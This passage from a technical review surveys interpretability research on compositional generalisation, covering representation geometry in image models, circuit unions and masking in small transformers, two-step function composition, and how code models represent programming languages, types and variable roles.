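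Standard training of such a classifier converges towards the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups. Here that boundary is where the first number equals 0.5. The red square's first number is 0.6, so the classifier labels it blue. The corrected readout (1, −0.75) would classify all four shapes correctly, but training does not find it because its gap is only 0.8, compared with 1. If we leave out the blue square instead of the red one, training finds the corrected readout.

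The boundary the classifier learns thus depends on which combination was missing. With perpendicular directions, it learns the same boundary every time, which is why the theorem's requirement of identical probabilities leads to right angles. The directions don't have to be perpendicular for the classifier to answer correctly. In this example, it gets all four shapes right at any positive cosine below 0.5, whichever shape is missing, though its confidence varies.

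Existing image models represent changes in different concepts, such as colour and shape, along directions that are fairly close to perpendicular. Uselis and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.09 to 0.12 between these directions in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

How a network acquires this geometry was the subject of an earlier set of experiments. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image networks from scratch and varied the share of combinations in the training data:

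| Share of combinations in training | Geometry | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Concepts entangled | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | Sums and right angles begin to emerge | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | Sums explain over 80% of the variance, cosines below 0.1 | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle range, a linear classifier trained on examples of every combination could identify each concept perfectly from the network's representations, but the network's own classifier didn't transfer to new combinations. Using four times as many images of the same combinations barely helped, and accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60 to 80 percentage points lower than on familiar ones. These accuracies are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the version of each network that did best on the test combinations. As in SCAN, more varied data improved both the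 geometry and the accuracy, so we can't tell from these experiments whether one caused the other.

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, intervened on the representations more directly. They trained small transformers on commands similar to SCAN's, with meaningless words mixed in. They added a penalty whenever a small network failed to predict the activation for "jump twice" from those for "jump" and "twice". Accuracy on new, longer commands improved significantly (p = 0.023).

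However, the penalty doesn't concern angles, and it is doubtful whether it measures compositionality. An and Du define the activation for "jump twice" as the average of the activations at its two words, and they predict it from those same activations. A function that averages its inputs would make this prediction correctly in any network, even one that isn't compositional. The improvement may therefore come from a side effect of the penalty, such as less varied activations.

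Generalisation is also possible without right angles. Uselis and colleagues (2025) prove that if activations are exact sums and the vectors for the individual values are linearly independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others correctly. With ten colours and ten shapes, a classifier could learn from 20 combinations and handle the remaining 80. The angles don't matter because one can solve for the individual vectors and then correct for their overlap. Real activations are not exact sums, so the proof only shows what is possible.

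Barin-Pacela and colleagues went further and allowed more concepts than dimensions. They generated artificial activations as sums of a few directions and withheld certain combinations from training. An algorithm then searched, separately for each activation, for a small set of directions that add up to it. When the algorithm was given the true directions, accuracy on the withheld combinations was about 97%, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000.

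When the algorithm had to learn the directions from data, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear classifier on the raw activations. With 5,000 concepts, the learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and the advantage disappeared. Sparse autoencoders were never consistently better than the linear classifier. Replacing their encoder with the search algorithm hardly helped, because the autoencoders' learned directions were also wrong.

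Overlap therefore doesn't have to cause failure if the process reading the activation has access to the directions and can search among them. A researcher can run this search for as many steps as needed, but a language model has only its remaining layers. The correlations found by Lu and colleagues don't establish whether those layers correct for overlap well enough.

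## Combining circuits: string edits and two-step functions

A model may also handle a combined task by uniting the circuits for its parts. A circuit is a set of components that suffices for a task. Researchers test this by switching components off, but the effect of switching off several together isn't always the sum of their separate effects. The table shows a model's percentage accuracy in three imaginary cases with two components.

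| | Either suffices | Both are needed | Effects add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the first on | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Only the second on | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Neither on | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If either component suffices, removing both destroys the behaviour but removing only one changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. If both are needed, removing either destroys the behaviour, so the two separate losses add up to 200 points, although the intact model scores only 100. Predicting the top row from the other three, as with the blue square, gives 200 in the first case, 0 in the second and the correct 100 in the third.

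The first two cases can arise even when the components' outputs add perfectly. Suppose each component contributes 1 along the same direction, and a later layer produces the answer only if the total reaches a threshold. Either component is enough if the threshold is 1, but both are needed if it is 2.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls the three cases OR, AND and ADDER gates, and finds all three in a circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The inputs to an AND gate almost always came from components with different functions, while OR gates usually linked functions in nearby layers.

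### A circuit for each string edit

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, looked for circuits in a transformer with 58 million parameters that edits strings of symbols. They trained it on about 83,000 commands built from ten operations. Six of these take a single string:

| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
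| reverse | D C B A |
| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

The other four operations take two strings and either join them, in either order, or delete one of them. The model's accuracy was 94% to 100% on one-string operations and 83% to 99.9% on two-string operations.

To find the circuit for an operation, Mondorf and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and trained a mask over the numbers that its attention and MLP modules output. The mask replaces each number $z_i$ with

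$$m_i z_i+(1-m_i)\,\bar z_i,\qquad m_i=\sigma(\beta s_i)$$

Here $\bar z_i$ is the average of that number over examples of the operation, $s_i$ is a value that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ maps any value into the range from 0 to 1. The training objective favors masks that preserve the full model's output and adds a penalty $\lambda$ for each number they keep. As $\beta$ increases during training, every $m_i$ moves towards 0 or 1. The numbers with $m_i=1$ form the circuit, and the others stay at their averages.

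The method worked on small transformers whose circuits were known because a compiler had built them from short programs. For four operations, it recovered every neuron in the circuit. On the trained model, the circuits closely reproduced the full model's output, with scores of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means identical.

A circuit's size depends on the penalty. The circuit for "copy" kept 13% of the numbers with the chosen penalty and 30% with a penalty a hundred times weaker. The weaker penalty also raised its score from 0.94 to 0.999. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that more complex operations use more of the model, because some two-string circuits were much larger, keeping up to 39% of the numbers. But they used a penalty ten times weaker for the two-string operations, and the same change enlarged the circuit for "repeat" from 20% to 32%.

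The circuit found also depends on the replacement values. Five circuits for one operation, trained with different random seeds, were identical, but replacing numbers with zero instead of their average produced notably different circuits. A circuit found this way is therefore one set of components that is sufficient under particular conditions, and there may be others. Circuits for programming-language syntax are also sensitive to such choices.

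### Shared components and shared abilities

Mondorf and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Most pairs scored between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for "reverse", "swap" and "shift" overlapped more, with scores of 0.36 to 0.42, and about 60% of the smaller circuit in each pair was also in the larger one. Two circuits that each contained a random 20% of the model would score about 0.11. The real circuits concentrate in the same kinds of module, so some of the overlap above this level may not be specific to the operations.

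A circuit for one operation can sometimes perform another. The "repeat" circuit copied strings with 90% accuracy, and the circuits for "echo" and "swap" also copied well. The "copy" circuit couldn't perform the other three operations, although repeating a string is just copying it twice. This asymmetry makes sense if the larger circuits contain most of the "copy" circuit along with other components.

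However, a circuit that shares many components with other circuits does not necessarily perform well on their tasks. The circuits for "reverse", "swap" and "shift" had some of the highest overlaps but performed worse on other tasks than most circuits did.

A circuit can also look more versatile than it is when two operations produce similar outputs. On "swap" commands, the "copy" circuit's output scored 0.64 for similarity to the full model's output, but swapping leaves the middle of a string unchanged, just as copying does. At the positions where the two operations require different symbols, the score was 0.01.

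### Joining two circuits

To join two circuits, Mondorf and colleagues kept every component that belonged to either and held the rest at the average values for the first circuit's operation. The table shows accuracy for some of these unions:

| Circuits joined | Tested on | First alone | Second alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat, reverse | echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| swap, repeat | reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
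| swap, reverse | shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| swap, repeat | shift | 7% | 1% | 31% |
| repeat, reverse | copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| swap, reverse | reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |
| swap, repeat | echo | 0% | 6% | 13% |
| swap, repeat | repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |

The first row is the most striking because neither circuit could echo a string on its own. In the last row, the union failed completely at repeating strings, although it contained every component of the "repeat" circuit, which succeeded 86% of the time. The union differs from that circuit because some components that were fixed at their averages are now active, and those still fixed are set to their averages for "swap". Joining the circuits in the opposite order could therefore give a different result.

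Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit shifts the first one's activations towards a region that suits another task the model can perform. A simpler explanation is that adding components to a circuit makes it more like the full model, so some abilities should return whichever components one adds. The full model already echoes strings almost perfectly, and every command names the operation it requires. Joining the "repeat" circuit with an equally large random set of components would show how much of the 78% is due to the "reverse" circuit.

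These unions also don't test whether the circuit for a combination is the union of the circuits for its parts, because "echo" is not a combination of "repeat" and "reverse" in the commands. A direct test would compare the circuit for a command such as "reverse shift A B C D" with the union of the circuits for "reverse" and "shift".

Even a perfect match would not explain how the model orders the two operations. Shifting A B C D and then reversing it gives A D C B, while reversing first and then shifting gives C B A D. Both commands have the same union of part circuits, just as the two sentences about the actor and the chef have the same sum of word vectors. The model would have to use the command's word order to determine which operation comes first.

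### Separate subnetworks for two conditions

In an earlier study, *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested whether a network keeps the parts of a task separate. They trained image networks to find the odd one out among four pictures. In one task, three pictures showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could learn the two conditions separately or learn a template for the whole pattern.

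Lepori and colleagues trained a mask over the network's weights to find a subnetwork for "inside". They then used two sets of test questions, one where the odd picture broke only "inside" and one where it broke only "contact". If the network computes the conditions separately, the subnetwork should do better on the "inside" questions than on the "contact" questions, and the rest of the network should show the opposite pattern. If the network uses a template, each part should do equally well on both sets.

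They tested two kinds of image network on three pairs of conditions, the third condition being the number of shapes. They also tested BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, on subject-verb and pronoun-antecedent agreement. In all 16 combinations of architecture, task and condition, the subnetworks were significantly better on their own condition. After the subnetwork was removed, the difference was significant in only eight of the 16 (five of twelve in vision and three of four in language).

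The second result is more informative, because training a mask can produce a subnetwork for almost anything. When Lepori and colleagues trained masks on networks with random weights, they also found subnetworks that handled one condition and not the other, but removing them did not have the expected effect. In ResNet50, one of the image networks, the results for three of the six conditions were no different from those in random networks. On the task that combined "contact" with "number", "contact" appeared to have its own subnetwork, while "number" was spread more widely.

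The comparison probably favours the trained networks. For each of them, Lepori and colleagues tried up to 24 mask settings and chose the one that most clearly separated the conditions after ablation on validation data. They used the same settings for the random networks without searching again. Using separate test data reduces the risk of selecting a lucky result, but it doesn't correct for tuning the settings only on the trained networks.

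Pretraining on ordinary text made BERT's subnetworks more consistently separate, but pretraining had no clear benefit for image networks. Those networks were pretrained only on pictures from the tasks, so the difference may come from the variety of the data rather than from language itself.

Even when a rule's two conditions are separate, the circuit for the whole rule needs another component to detect that both hold, as with blue squares, so it isn't a union of the circuits for each condition.

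### Through the middle or straight to the answer

In a two-step function, the output of the first step is the input to the second. If *x* is a book title, *f*(*x*) can be its author and *g*(*f*(*x*)) the author's year of birth. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, examined 18 such tasks, including ones involving facts, translation and arithmetic. Their prompts gave ten examples of inputs and answers without describing either step.

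Models often fail to combine steps they can perform separately. Lu and colleagues tried to predict this kind of failure from angles. When Llama 3 3B could do both steps of a question, it still got the combined question wrong 20% to 100% of the time, depending on the task. On four of the tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 39% for the 405-billion-parameter one. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which can write out intermediate steps before answering. All these models are now at least a year old.

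Khandelwal and Pavlick studied how a model reached correct answers by applying its final output step to activations in earlier layers and checking how highly each possible word ranked. This method, called the logit lens, reveals words that an activation already encodes in the same form as the output. For example, if an author's name ranks first in an earlier layer than the year that answers the question, the model probably found the author first.

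The results differed sharply between tasks. When the task was to give the Spanish word for the opposite of "bogus", "authentic" appeared before "auténtico", and nearly every question of this type followed the same pattern. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared. Even adding 10 to a number and doubling the result gave a different pattern from adding 100 and doubling. In 82% of all examples, the intermediate answer was either clearly present or almost absent.

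The logit lens can't prove that the model uses an intermediate answer, so Khandelwal and Pavlick also copied activations between prompts. For example, one could take the activation that encodes "practical" from a prompt for the German opposite of "philosophical" and copy it into a prompt for the Spanish opposite of "bogus". If the activation supplies the intermediate answer, "práctico" should become more likely, although it answers neither prompt. On average, such answers did become more likely, but so did the German answers, so the copied activations also carried information about the second step or the final answer.

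There is less evidence that the other tasks skip the middle step. A director's identity could be present in a form that the logit lens doesn't detect. A different decoding method gave broadly similar patterns, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

### When a single vector covers both steps

Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that models go straight to the answer when one vector can replace both steps, as in the word2vec analogies. For each task, they therefore looked for a single vector *t* such that

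$$u\big(g(f(x))\big)\approx e(x)+t$$

Here *e*(*x*) is the input's embedding and *u* is the vector the model uses to score a word as its next output. They fitted *t* to 100 examples and measured the cosine between the two sides on the rest. The intermediate answer appeared less often in tasks where the cosine was higher. For Llama 3 3B, this relationship had an r² of 0.65 across the twelve tasks with enough correct answers, and the average over five models was almost the same. When they allowed any linear map instead of a single added vector, the relationship was weaker, with an average r² of 0.53.

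This pattern suggests that a model treats a frequent or regular combination as a single step and computes the intermediate answer only when it has no such shortcut. But the fit can be good even without a regular relation between input and answer. Birth years probably have similar output vectors, so a prediction near their average would have a high cosine similarity to the correct answer for any film. Consistent with this, the fit for the second step alone, which has the same answers as the whole task, was also closely related to the mechanism (r² = 0.51), while the fit for the first step was not (r² = 0.02). Repeating the analysis with shuffled answers would show how much of the fit depends on the input.

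The direct route was not clearly less accurate. How often the intermediate answer appeared explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks, and in some tasks that answer also appeared when the final answer was wrong. A model that computes the intermediate answer could reuse the circuit components for both steps, provided that those for the second step come late enough to receive the first step's result, but a model that computes the final answer directly may use neither set.

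### One circuit for many functions

Small transformers trained on artificial tasks show more precisely how components can be reused. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) studied a model with two encoder and two decoder layers that learns new functions from its prompt. For example, a prompt might define A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and state that "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". To interpret "A S B", the model has to work out that S outputs its right argument, then its left, then its right again, which gives "blue red blue". The model answered 94% of new problems correctly.

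The model has no separate circuit for each function. Its attention heads, which move information between tokens, trace each colour in the example to its position on the left-hand side, then retrieve the colours at the same positions in the question. Classifiers trained on the activations couldn't identify the function at all. When Tang and colleagues swapped the position information of the two arguments, the model's accuracy fell to 76% and its outputs shifted towards the swapped colours. The circuit doesn't generalise far, since writing "S A B" instead of "A S B" reduced performance to chance.

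This model contains examples of both the either-or and the both-needed case. Several heads do similar work at each step, and removing any single head hardly affected overall performance. By contrast, for a colour in the example, one head provides the position of its symbol and another provides the position of the function. The model needs both to calculate the symbol's position relative to the function, and removing either head disrupted this calculation.

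Tang and colleagues therefore used two tests. Keeping one head and removing all the others identifies heads that can do a job alone, but misses those that work only together. Removing just one head finds those, but misses heads that another head can replace.

The same problem affects masks trained with a size penalty, because the penalty favours removing one of two components that have the same function. If the circuits for two operations keep different duplicates, their measured overlap understates how much the operations have in common.

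Components can also work in sequence. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small transformer adds numbers that the prompt has assigned to variables. Attention in the second layer finds the numbers for the right variables, and the last MLP adds them using modular arithmetic, as in the tasks with months. The same addition circuit can therefore work for any pair of variables.

*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) goes further by extracting the parts for addition, multiplication and squaring from one trained network and connecting them in new ways. The parts could be reused without retraining to calculate *a*(*a* + *b*), which can be computed by adding and then multiplying, or as *a*² + *ab*. The researchers specified the order, so the parts formed a chain rather than a union. According to Lepori and colleagues, a 2021 study also found different subnetworks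 for addition and multiplication, but its subnetworks for parts of compositional datasets often failed on other parts.

Good performance doesn't guarantee that a model reuses its representations. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026), small transformers learned sequences that combined one of three functions with one of eight artificial languages. One model reused its representation of a function across languages. Another, with dense attention, predicted the sequences about equally well but reused its representations much less.

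Larger language models may also have circuits that serve many rules. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, traced a circuit with three successive stages in three model families. The first stage represents the prompt's items abstractly, the second infers the rule and the third retrieves the answer. Parts of this circuit already worked when the prompt contained too few examples for the model to answer reliably. When the prompt contained no examples, adding a function vector (an activation that encodes a rule) raised accuracy to as much as 86%. The vector largely replaced the second stage but worked only if the third was intact.

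## Syntax and types in code models

Programming languages separate form from content more strictly than English does, so code is a good place to look for parts that combine. A language's syntax is its rules for writing programs, including its keywords, brackets and word order. A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number, a piece of text, or a true-or-false value. The table shows a function that adds two whole numbers, written in three languages.

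| Language | Function |
|---|---|
| Python | `def add(a: int, b: int) -> int: return a + b` |
| TypeScript | `function add(a: number, b: number): number { return a + b; }` |
| Rust | `fn add(a: i32, b: i32) -> i32 { a + b }` |

The variables `a` and `b` hold the two numbers. The type annotation after each one specifies what kind of value it holds, and another annotation specifies the type of the result. A whole number has the type `int` in Python, and `i32` in Rust if it takes up 32 bits of memory. TypeScript normally uses `number`, which also covers fractions.

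To continue the Rust function after the arrow, a model needs to represent both the language and the return type. In the two-factor split, these are the factors, and the interaction term is whatever is specific to the combination "integer in Rust".

### Why language and type might add

Integers behave much the same in every programming language. Programs add them, compare them and count with them, so a model could use one contribution for "integer" everywhere and add another for the language.

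A sum of separate contributions from the language and the type can select the right spelling, even though `i32` is right only if the language is Rust and the type is an integer. Suppose the language adds 2 to the score of every type name in that language, and the type adds 2 to the score of every name for that type. In a Rust function that returns an integer, `i32` scores 4, Rust's `String` and Python's `int` score 2 each, and Python's `str` scores 0. A language model turns scores into probabilities in a way that favours the highest score, and with these four candidates `i32` gets 78%. If the contributions are 5 instead of 2, it gets 99%. The model therefore doesn't need an interaction term to spell type names correctly, whereas it does need one to compute the interval between two months.

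Differences between the type systems are a better reason to expect an interaction. Rust functions must declare the types of their parameters and any return value, but Python and TypeScript make annotations optional. A model may therefore represent the return type strongly at the end of a Rust signature and only weakly in Python, where programmers often leave it out. If "integer" contributes twice as much in Rust as in Python, the interaction term isn't zero. The types also don't match one to one across languages. Python and Rust distinguish whole numbers from fractions, but TypeScript normally doesn't, so the distinction is less useful for predicting TypeScript code.

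### Edits that mislead the model

Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, studied how two versions of StarCoderBase, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, fill in missing type annotations in Python and TypeScript. They took programs from GitHub, removed one annotation and kept the cases where the model restored it correctly.

StarCoderBase can fill a gap in the middle of a text. The prompt contains the code before the gap, then the code after it, and the model writes the missing piece at the end. The activation at the last token can therefore depend on the whole program, including the lines that show how the program uses the variable.

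Lucchetti and Guha then edited each program without changing what it does. They renamed variables or types, or deleted other annotations, until the model's prediction was wrong. In one program, the correct type was `dict`, Python's type for a lookup table. When they renamed the variable from `config` to `__tmp0`, the smaller model predicted `Repository`. A model that inferred types only from how the program uses each variable would not make this mistake.

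To correct such errors, they calculated a steering vector for each layer $\ell$:

$$t_\ell=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x^+,x^-)\in D}\big(A_\ell(x^+)-A_\ell(x^-)\big)$$

Here $x^+$ is an original program, $x^-$ is its edited version, $A_\ell$ is the activation at the last token, and $D$ is the set of pairs. They added these vectors to the activations for edited programs not used to compute them. In the smaller model, they did this at five neighbouring layers.

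The table shows how often the smaller model then gave the right type. Without steering, the figure would be 0% everywhere, because the test contains only programs that the model gets wrong.

| Edit | Python, random vector | Python, own vector | Python, TypeScript vector | TypeScript, random vector | TypeScript, own vector | TypeScript, Python vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types renamed | 10% | 90% | 85% | 11% | 75% | 77% |
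| Annotations deleted | 20% | 48% | 38% | 31% | 41% | 36% |
| Variables renamed | 17% | 24% | 24% | 26% | 29% | 20% |
| All kinds of edit | 16% | 36% | 27% | 11% | 51% | 34% |

Steering works very well for renamed types, and the larger model gave similar results (84% in Python and 69% in TypeScript). For renamed variables, the smaller model did little better with the calculated vector than with a random one. Even random vectors help, probably because some wrong answers score only slightly higher than the right one, so almost any disturbance can reverse their order.

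### What the borrowed vectors show

Lucchetti and Guha conclude that Python and TypeScript share a mechanism for predicting types, and that a vector from one language works nearly as well in the other. This is true for edits that rename types. When all kinds of edits are combined, a vector from the other language improves on a random vector by 11 percentage points in Python and 23 in TypeScript, a little more than half the 20 and 40 points gained with the language's own vector.

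Even perfect transfer between languages would not show that language and type contribute additively to the activations. Both programs in a pair are in the same language and have the same correct type, so subtracting their activations cancels the contributions of language and type, along with any interaction between them, however large. The subtraction leaves the effect of the edits, averaged over many types. Transfer tests whether that effect depends on the language.

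Success on this narrower point also shows only that the vectors share a useful component. Suppose the Python vector is (3, 1) and the TypeScript vector is (3, −1). If the prediction depends only on the first number, each vector works perfectly in both languages, but the effects of the edits still differ between the languages in the second number.

The shared component might also have less to do with types than Lucchetti and Guha suggest. Names such as `Type0` and `__tmp0` are unusual in real code. If the edits introduce similar names in both languages, a vector that counteracts the effect of strange names would also transfer between them.

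In the 2025 version of the paper, Lucchetti and Guha tested five models from four families, including Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. In TypeScript, steering corrected 50% to 60% of the errors from all kinds of edit and up to 80% of those from renamed types. They again found that vectors transfer between the languages. Putting solved examples into the prompt hardly helped on problems that steering could correct. When a model gave the vague answer `any`, which accepts every kind of value, steering didn't lead it to a specific type. This fits the calculation above, in which the individual types cancel.

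They interpret the results as evidence that models have a robust mechanism for working out types and that the edits keep it from activating. However, most of the models were trained on the original programs. A model may have remembered the right annotation rather than worked it out, and steering may have helped it recognize an edited program as one it had seen. Testing the models on programs written after their training ended would distinguish these explanations.

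### Reading types across languages

North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (2025), in *Beyond Syntax*, came closer to studying language and type together. They searched three older models for attention heads that link a variable's name to its type in Python, Java and Go. Each model had heads that did this in all three languages, although their declaration syntax differs.

They then trained small classifiers on code in one language to identify a variable's type from the activation at its name, and tested them on all three languages. They repeated the test after switching off the shared heads. The table gives the accuracy. The middle three columns show classifiers tested on the language they were trained on.

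| Model | Other languages, heads on | Python, heads off | Java, heads off | Go, heads off | Other languages, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 95–100% | 55% | 85% | 40% | 20–75% |
| GPT-J 6B | 95–100% | 30% | 95% | 85% | 25–60% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 72–99% | 44% | 98% | 91% | 28–56% |

With the heads on, a classifier trained only on Python could identify types in Java almost perfectly. This would be unlikely if the model represented types in unrelated ways in each language. But a classifier can ignore any directions it doesn't need, so the activations could still contain a substantial interaction term.

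The results with the heads off suggest that there is an interaction term between type and language. In GPT-J and Pythia, most of the type information for Java and Go survived, but mainly in a form that only a classifier trained on the same language could use. North and colleagues suggest that the classifiers use features of each language's syntax instead. A signal that indicates a type in one language but not in another would be part of the interaction term.

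The evidence is indirect because North and colleagues trained the classifiers on the intact models. Switching off heads produces activations unlike those the classifiers were trained on, which could disrupt a classifier more when the language is also unfamiliar. Training new classifiers on the altered activations would show how much shared information remains. They also didn't test whether the models use the language-specific signals, and they didn't split the activations into separate terms.

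### Searching for a syntax circuit

If a model combined separate circuits for syntax and types, researchers should be able to find the syntax circuit on its own. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (October 2026) searched five base code models and their instruction-tuned versions for the components that lead a model to write Rust, C# or PHP instead of Python.

Their main prompts contain a comment that names the language, a short example function, and the comment again. The next token should open a new function, with `fn` in Rust or `def` in Python. They scored each prompt as

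$$\Delta_M=\sum_{t\in V_{\text{target}}}p(t)-\sum_{t\in V_{\text{Python}}}p(t)$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability of the next token *t*, and the two sets contain tokens typical of the target language and of Python. The score runs from −1 for certain Python to 1 for the certain target language. Prompts in the target language scored about 1.6 higher than Python prompts on average in the base models.

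The search for a circuit had three steps:

1. Replace each attention head or MLP in turn with its average output, rank the components by how much the score falls, and keep the top 12 or the top 40. This number is the budget.
2. Copy the outputs of these components from a Rust prompt, for example, into the matching Python prompt. Starting with the most effective component, add others until the change reaches 90% of what the whole set achieves.
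3. Compare the resulting circuit with 30 random sets of the same size, with a correction for the number of tests.

The table shows the number of combinations of model and target language in which each test succeeded. The last column shows results for ordinary functions instead of the artificial prompts.

| | Base models, budget 12 | Base models, budget 40 | Instruction-tuned models, budget 12 | Base models, ordinary code, budget 12 |
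|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit beats random sets | 1 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 10 |
| Copying it makes a Python prompt favour the target language | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 10 |
| Steering makes target syntax the likeliest next token | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 10 |

With the same base models, a researcher who kept 12 components would probably conclude that no small circuit controls the choice of language, while one who kept 40 would find circuits in six cases.

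A circuit can also beat random sets and still have a small effect. Of the six circuits found with the larger budget, four moved the score by less than 5% of the difference between the Python and target prompts. The strongest, for PHP in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, moved it by 71% of that difference and contained only four components. Yet the search found no significant circuit for this language and model with the smaller budget. One possible reason is that the search ranks components by removing them one at a time, so it may miss components that can replace one another.

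In five significant results, copying activations from the target language had the opposite of the intended effect and made Python more likely. In all five, the search had found no small subset and had kept every candidate. Kumar and colleagues treat such results as a sign that the search failed, rather than as a sign of a circuit that opposes the target language.

The choice of prompts mattered even more than the budget. On ordinary functions, the difference between the languages fell from about 1.6 to at most 0.012, because the model was usually not about to write a keyword at the measured position. The artificial prompts create a point where the model must commit to a language. All 64 pairs of these prompts come from four templates, so the significance tests may exaggerate how well the findings would extend to other code.

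The evidence doesn't justify calling any of these sets "the syntax circuit". The successful circuits occupied different layers in different models, and only one combination of model and language passed the test with both budgets. The scores also concern which keyword comes first, not whether the model can write correct Rust. Without a stable syntax circuit, researchers can't yet test whether the circuit for typed Rust code is the union of a syntax circuit and a type circuit.

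### A direction without a small circuit

Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) had more success with steering in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*. In three open code models, adding a vector at one or more layers substantially increased how often the model wrote in the chosen programming language when the prompt didn't name one. The vectors often had an effect even when the prompt asked for a different language.

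The two results may be compatible. Rahman and colleagues added their vectors to the model's activations, while Kumar and colleagues changed only the outputs of the components in a circuit. If a hundred components each supplied 1% of the direction for "Rust", no small set of them would have much effect, but their sum would still be a usable direction. A concept can therefore have a simple representation in an activation even if no small circuit produces it. The prompts also differed, and a comment containing "Python" works against steering towards Rust.

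### Neurons for one language and neurons for all

In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) scored individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for each of five languages. They multiplied the size of a neuron's output by how sensitive the model's prediction error is to that output. A neuron counted as specific to a language if its highest score was at least 1.5 times its second highest. In total, fewer than 0.7% of the neurons qualified across the five languages.

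The researchers then switched off the neurons for one language at a time and gave the model programming problems. The table shows the relative change in the share of problems that Llama solved within three attempts. The last column shows the change in the same language when they switched off an equal number of random neurons instead.

| Neurons switched off | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript | Own language, random neurons |
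|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | −86% | −36% | +4% | −28% | −24% | −35% |
| Java | −9% | −44% | −3% | +2% | +12% | +4% |
| Python | −38% | −26% | −83% | −23% | −78% | −18% |
| Go | −19% | 0% | −4% | −88% | +7% | −5% |

There are only 315 Go neurons, and removing them hardly affects Python. The Python neurons are much less specific, because removing them damages JavaScript almost as much as Python. In Qwen, removing the Python neurons barely affected JavaScript, but it reduced Python performance by only 43%, compared with 29% for random neurons. How cleanly the languages separate therefore depends on both the model and the pair of languages.

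A larger group of neurons, just under 0.9% of the total in Llama, was important for all five languages. Without these neurons, neither model solved any problems. Removing the same number of random neurons from Llama cut performance by 54% to 77%, so this group matters more than its size explains.

As with circuits, the result depends on the method. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a measure based only on how often neurons are active. They found language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1 for most languages, but not for Java or C#, whose patterns closely resemble those of other languages. Yin and colleagues also tried this measure, and removing the neurons it assigned to Java slightly improved the model's performance on Java. Their own measure, which also considers the effect on the model's predictions, found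 1,008 Java neurons whose removal cut performance by 44%.

Neither method can distinguish the effect of a language from an interaction between language and type. A neuron active for every Rust program and one active only for integers in Rust would both count as specific to Rust. Recording each neuron's activity separately for every type would distinguish the two.

The studies agree more closely on which layers represent different languages most similarly. Yin and colleagues compared programs that solve the same problem in different languages and found that their average activations were most alike in the middle layers, around layers 8 to 15 of the 32 in Llama. In the same region, a linear classifier was least accurate at identifying a token's grammatical role in the code. Kargaran and colleagues applied the logit lens and found English words and programming keywords in intermediate layers,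 before the expected output became dominant. Neurons exclusive to a single language were mostly in the last layers. An interaction between language and type might therefore be small in the middle layers and grow towards the end, where the model produces the spelling specific to the output language.

### What a variable is for

Types describe what kind of value a variable holds, but two integer variables can play different roles. One may count the passes through a loop, while another keeps the largest number seen so far. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models represent such roles. It used eleven roles from research on how people understand programs, including the "stepper", which moves through a predictable sequence, and the "gatherer", which accumulates a total.

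They labelled variables automatically in 126,926 files and paired each variable that had a given role with one that did not. Linear classifiers on the activations of five models ranked a random variable with the role above a random one without it with a probability of about 0.91, where chance is 0.5. The best single latent of a sparse autoencoder reached only 0.72 to 0.78, but a combination of 64 latents reached 0.85 to 0.88. A role may therefore lack a latent of its own even if a linear classifier can detect it in the activations.

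Variable names explain little of this result. When Vasson and colleagues gave the variables neutral names, the score fell by less than two percentage points. When an edit removed a variable's role, the classifiers gave the original program a higher score than the edited one in 81% to 88% of pairs. But with a fixed threshold, they still assigned the old role to about 70% of the edited variables, so they may rely partly on surrounding code that usually accompanies the role.

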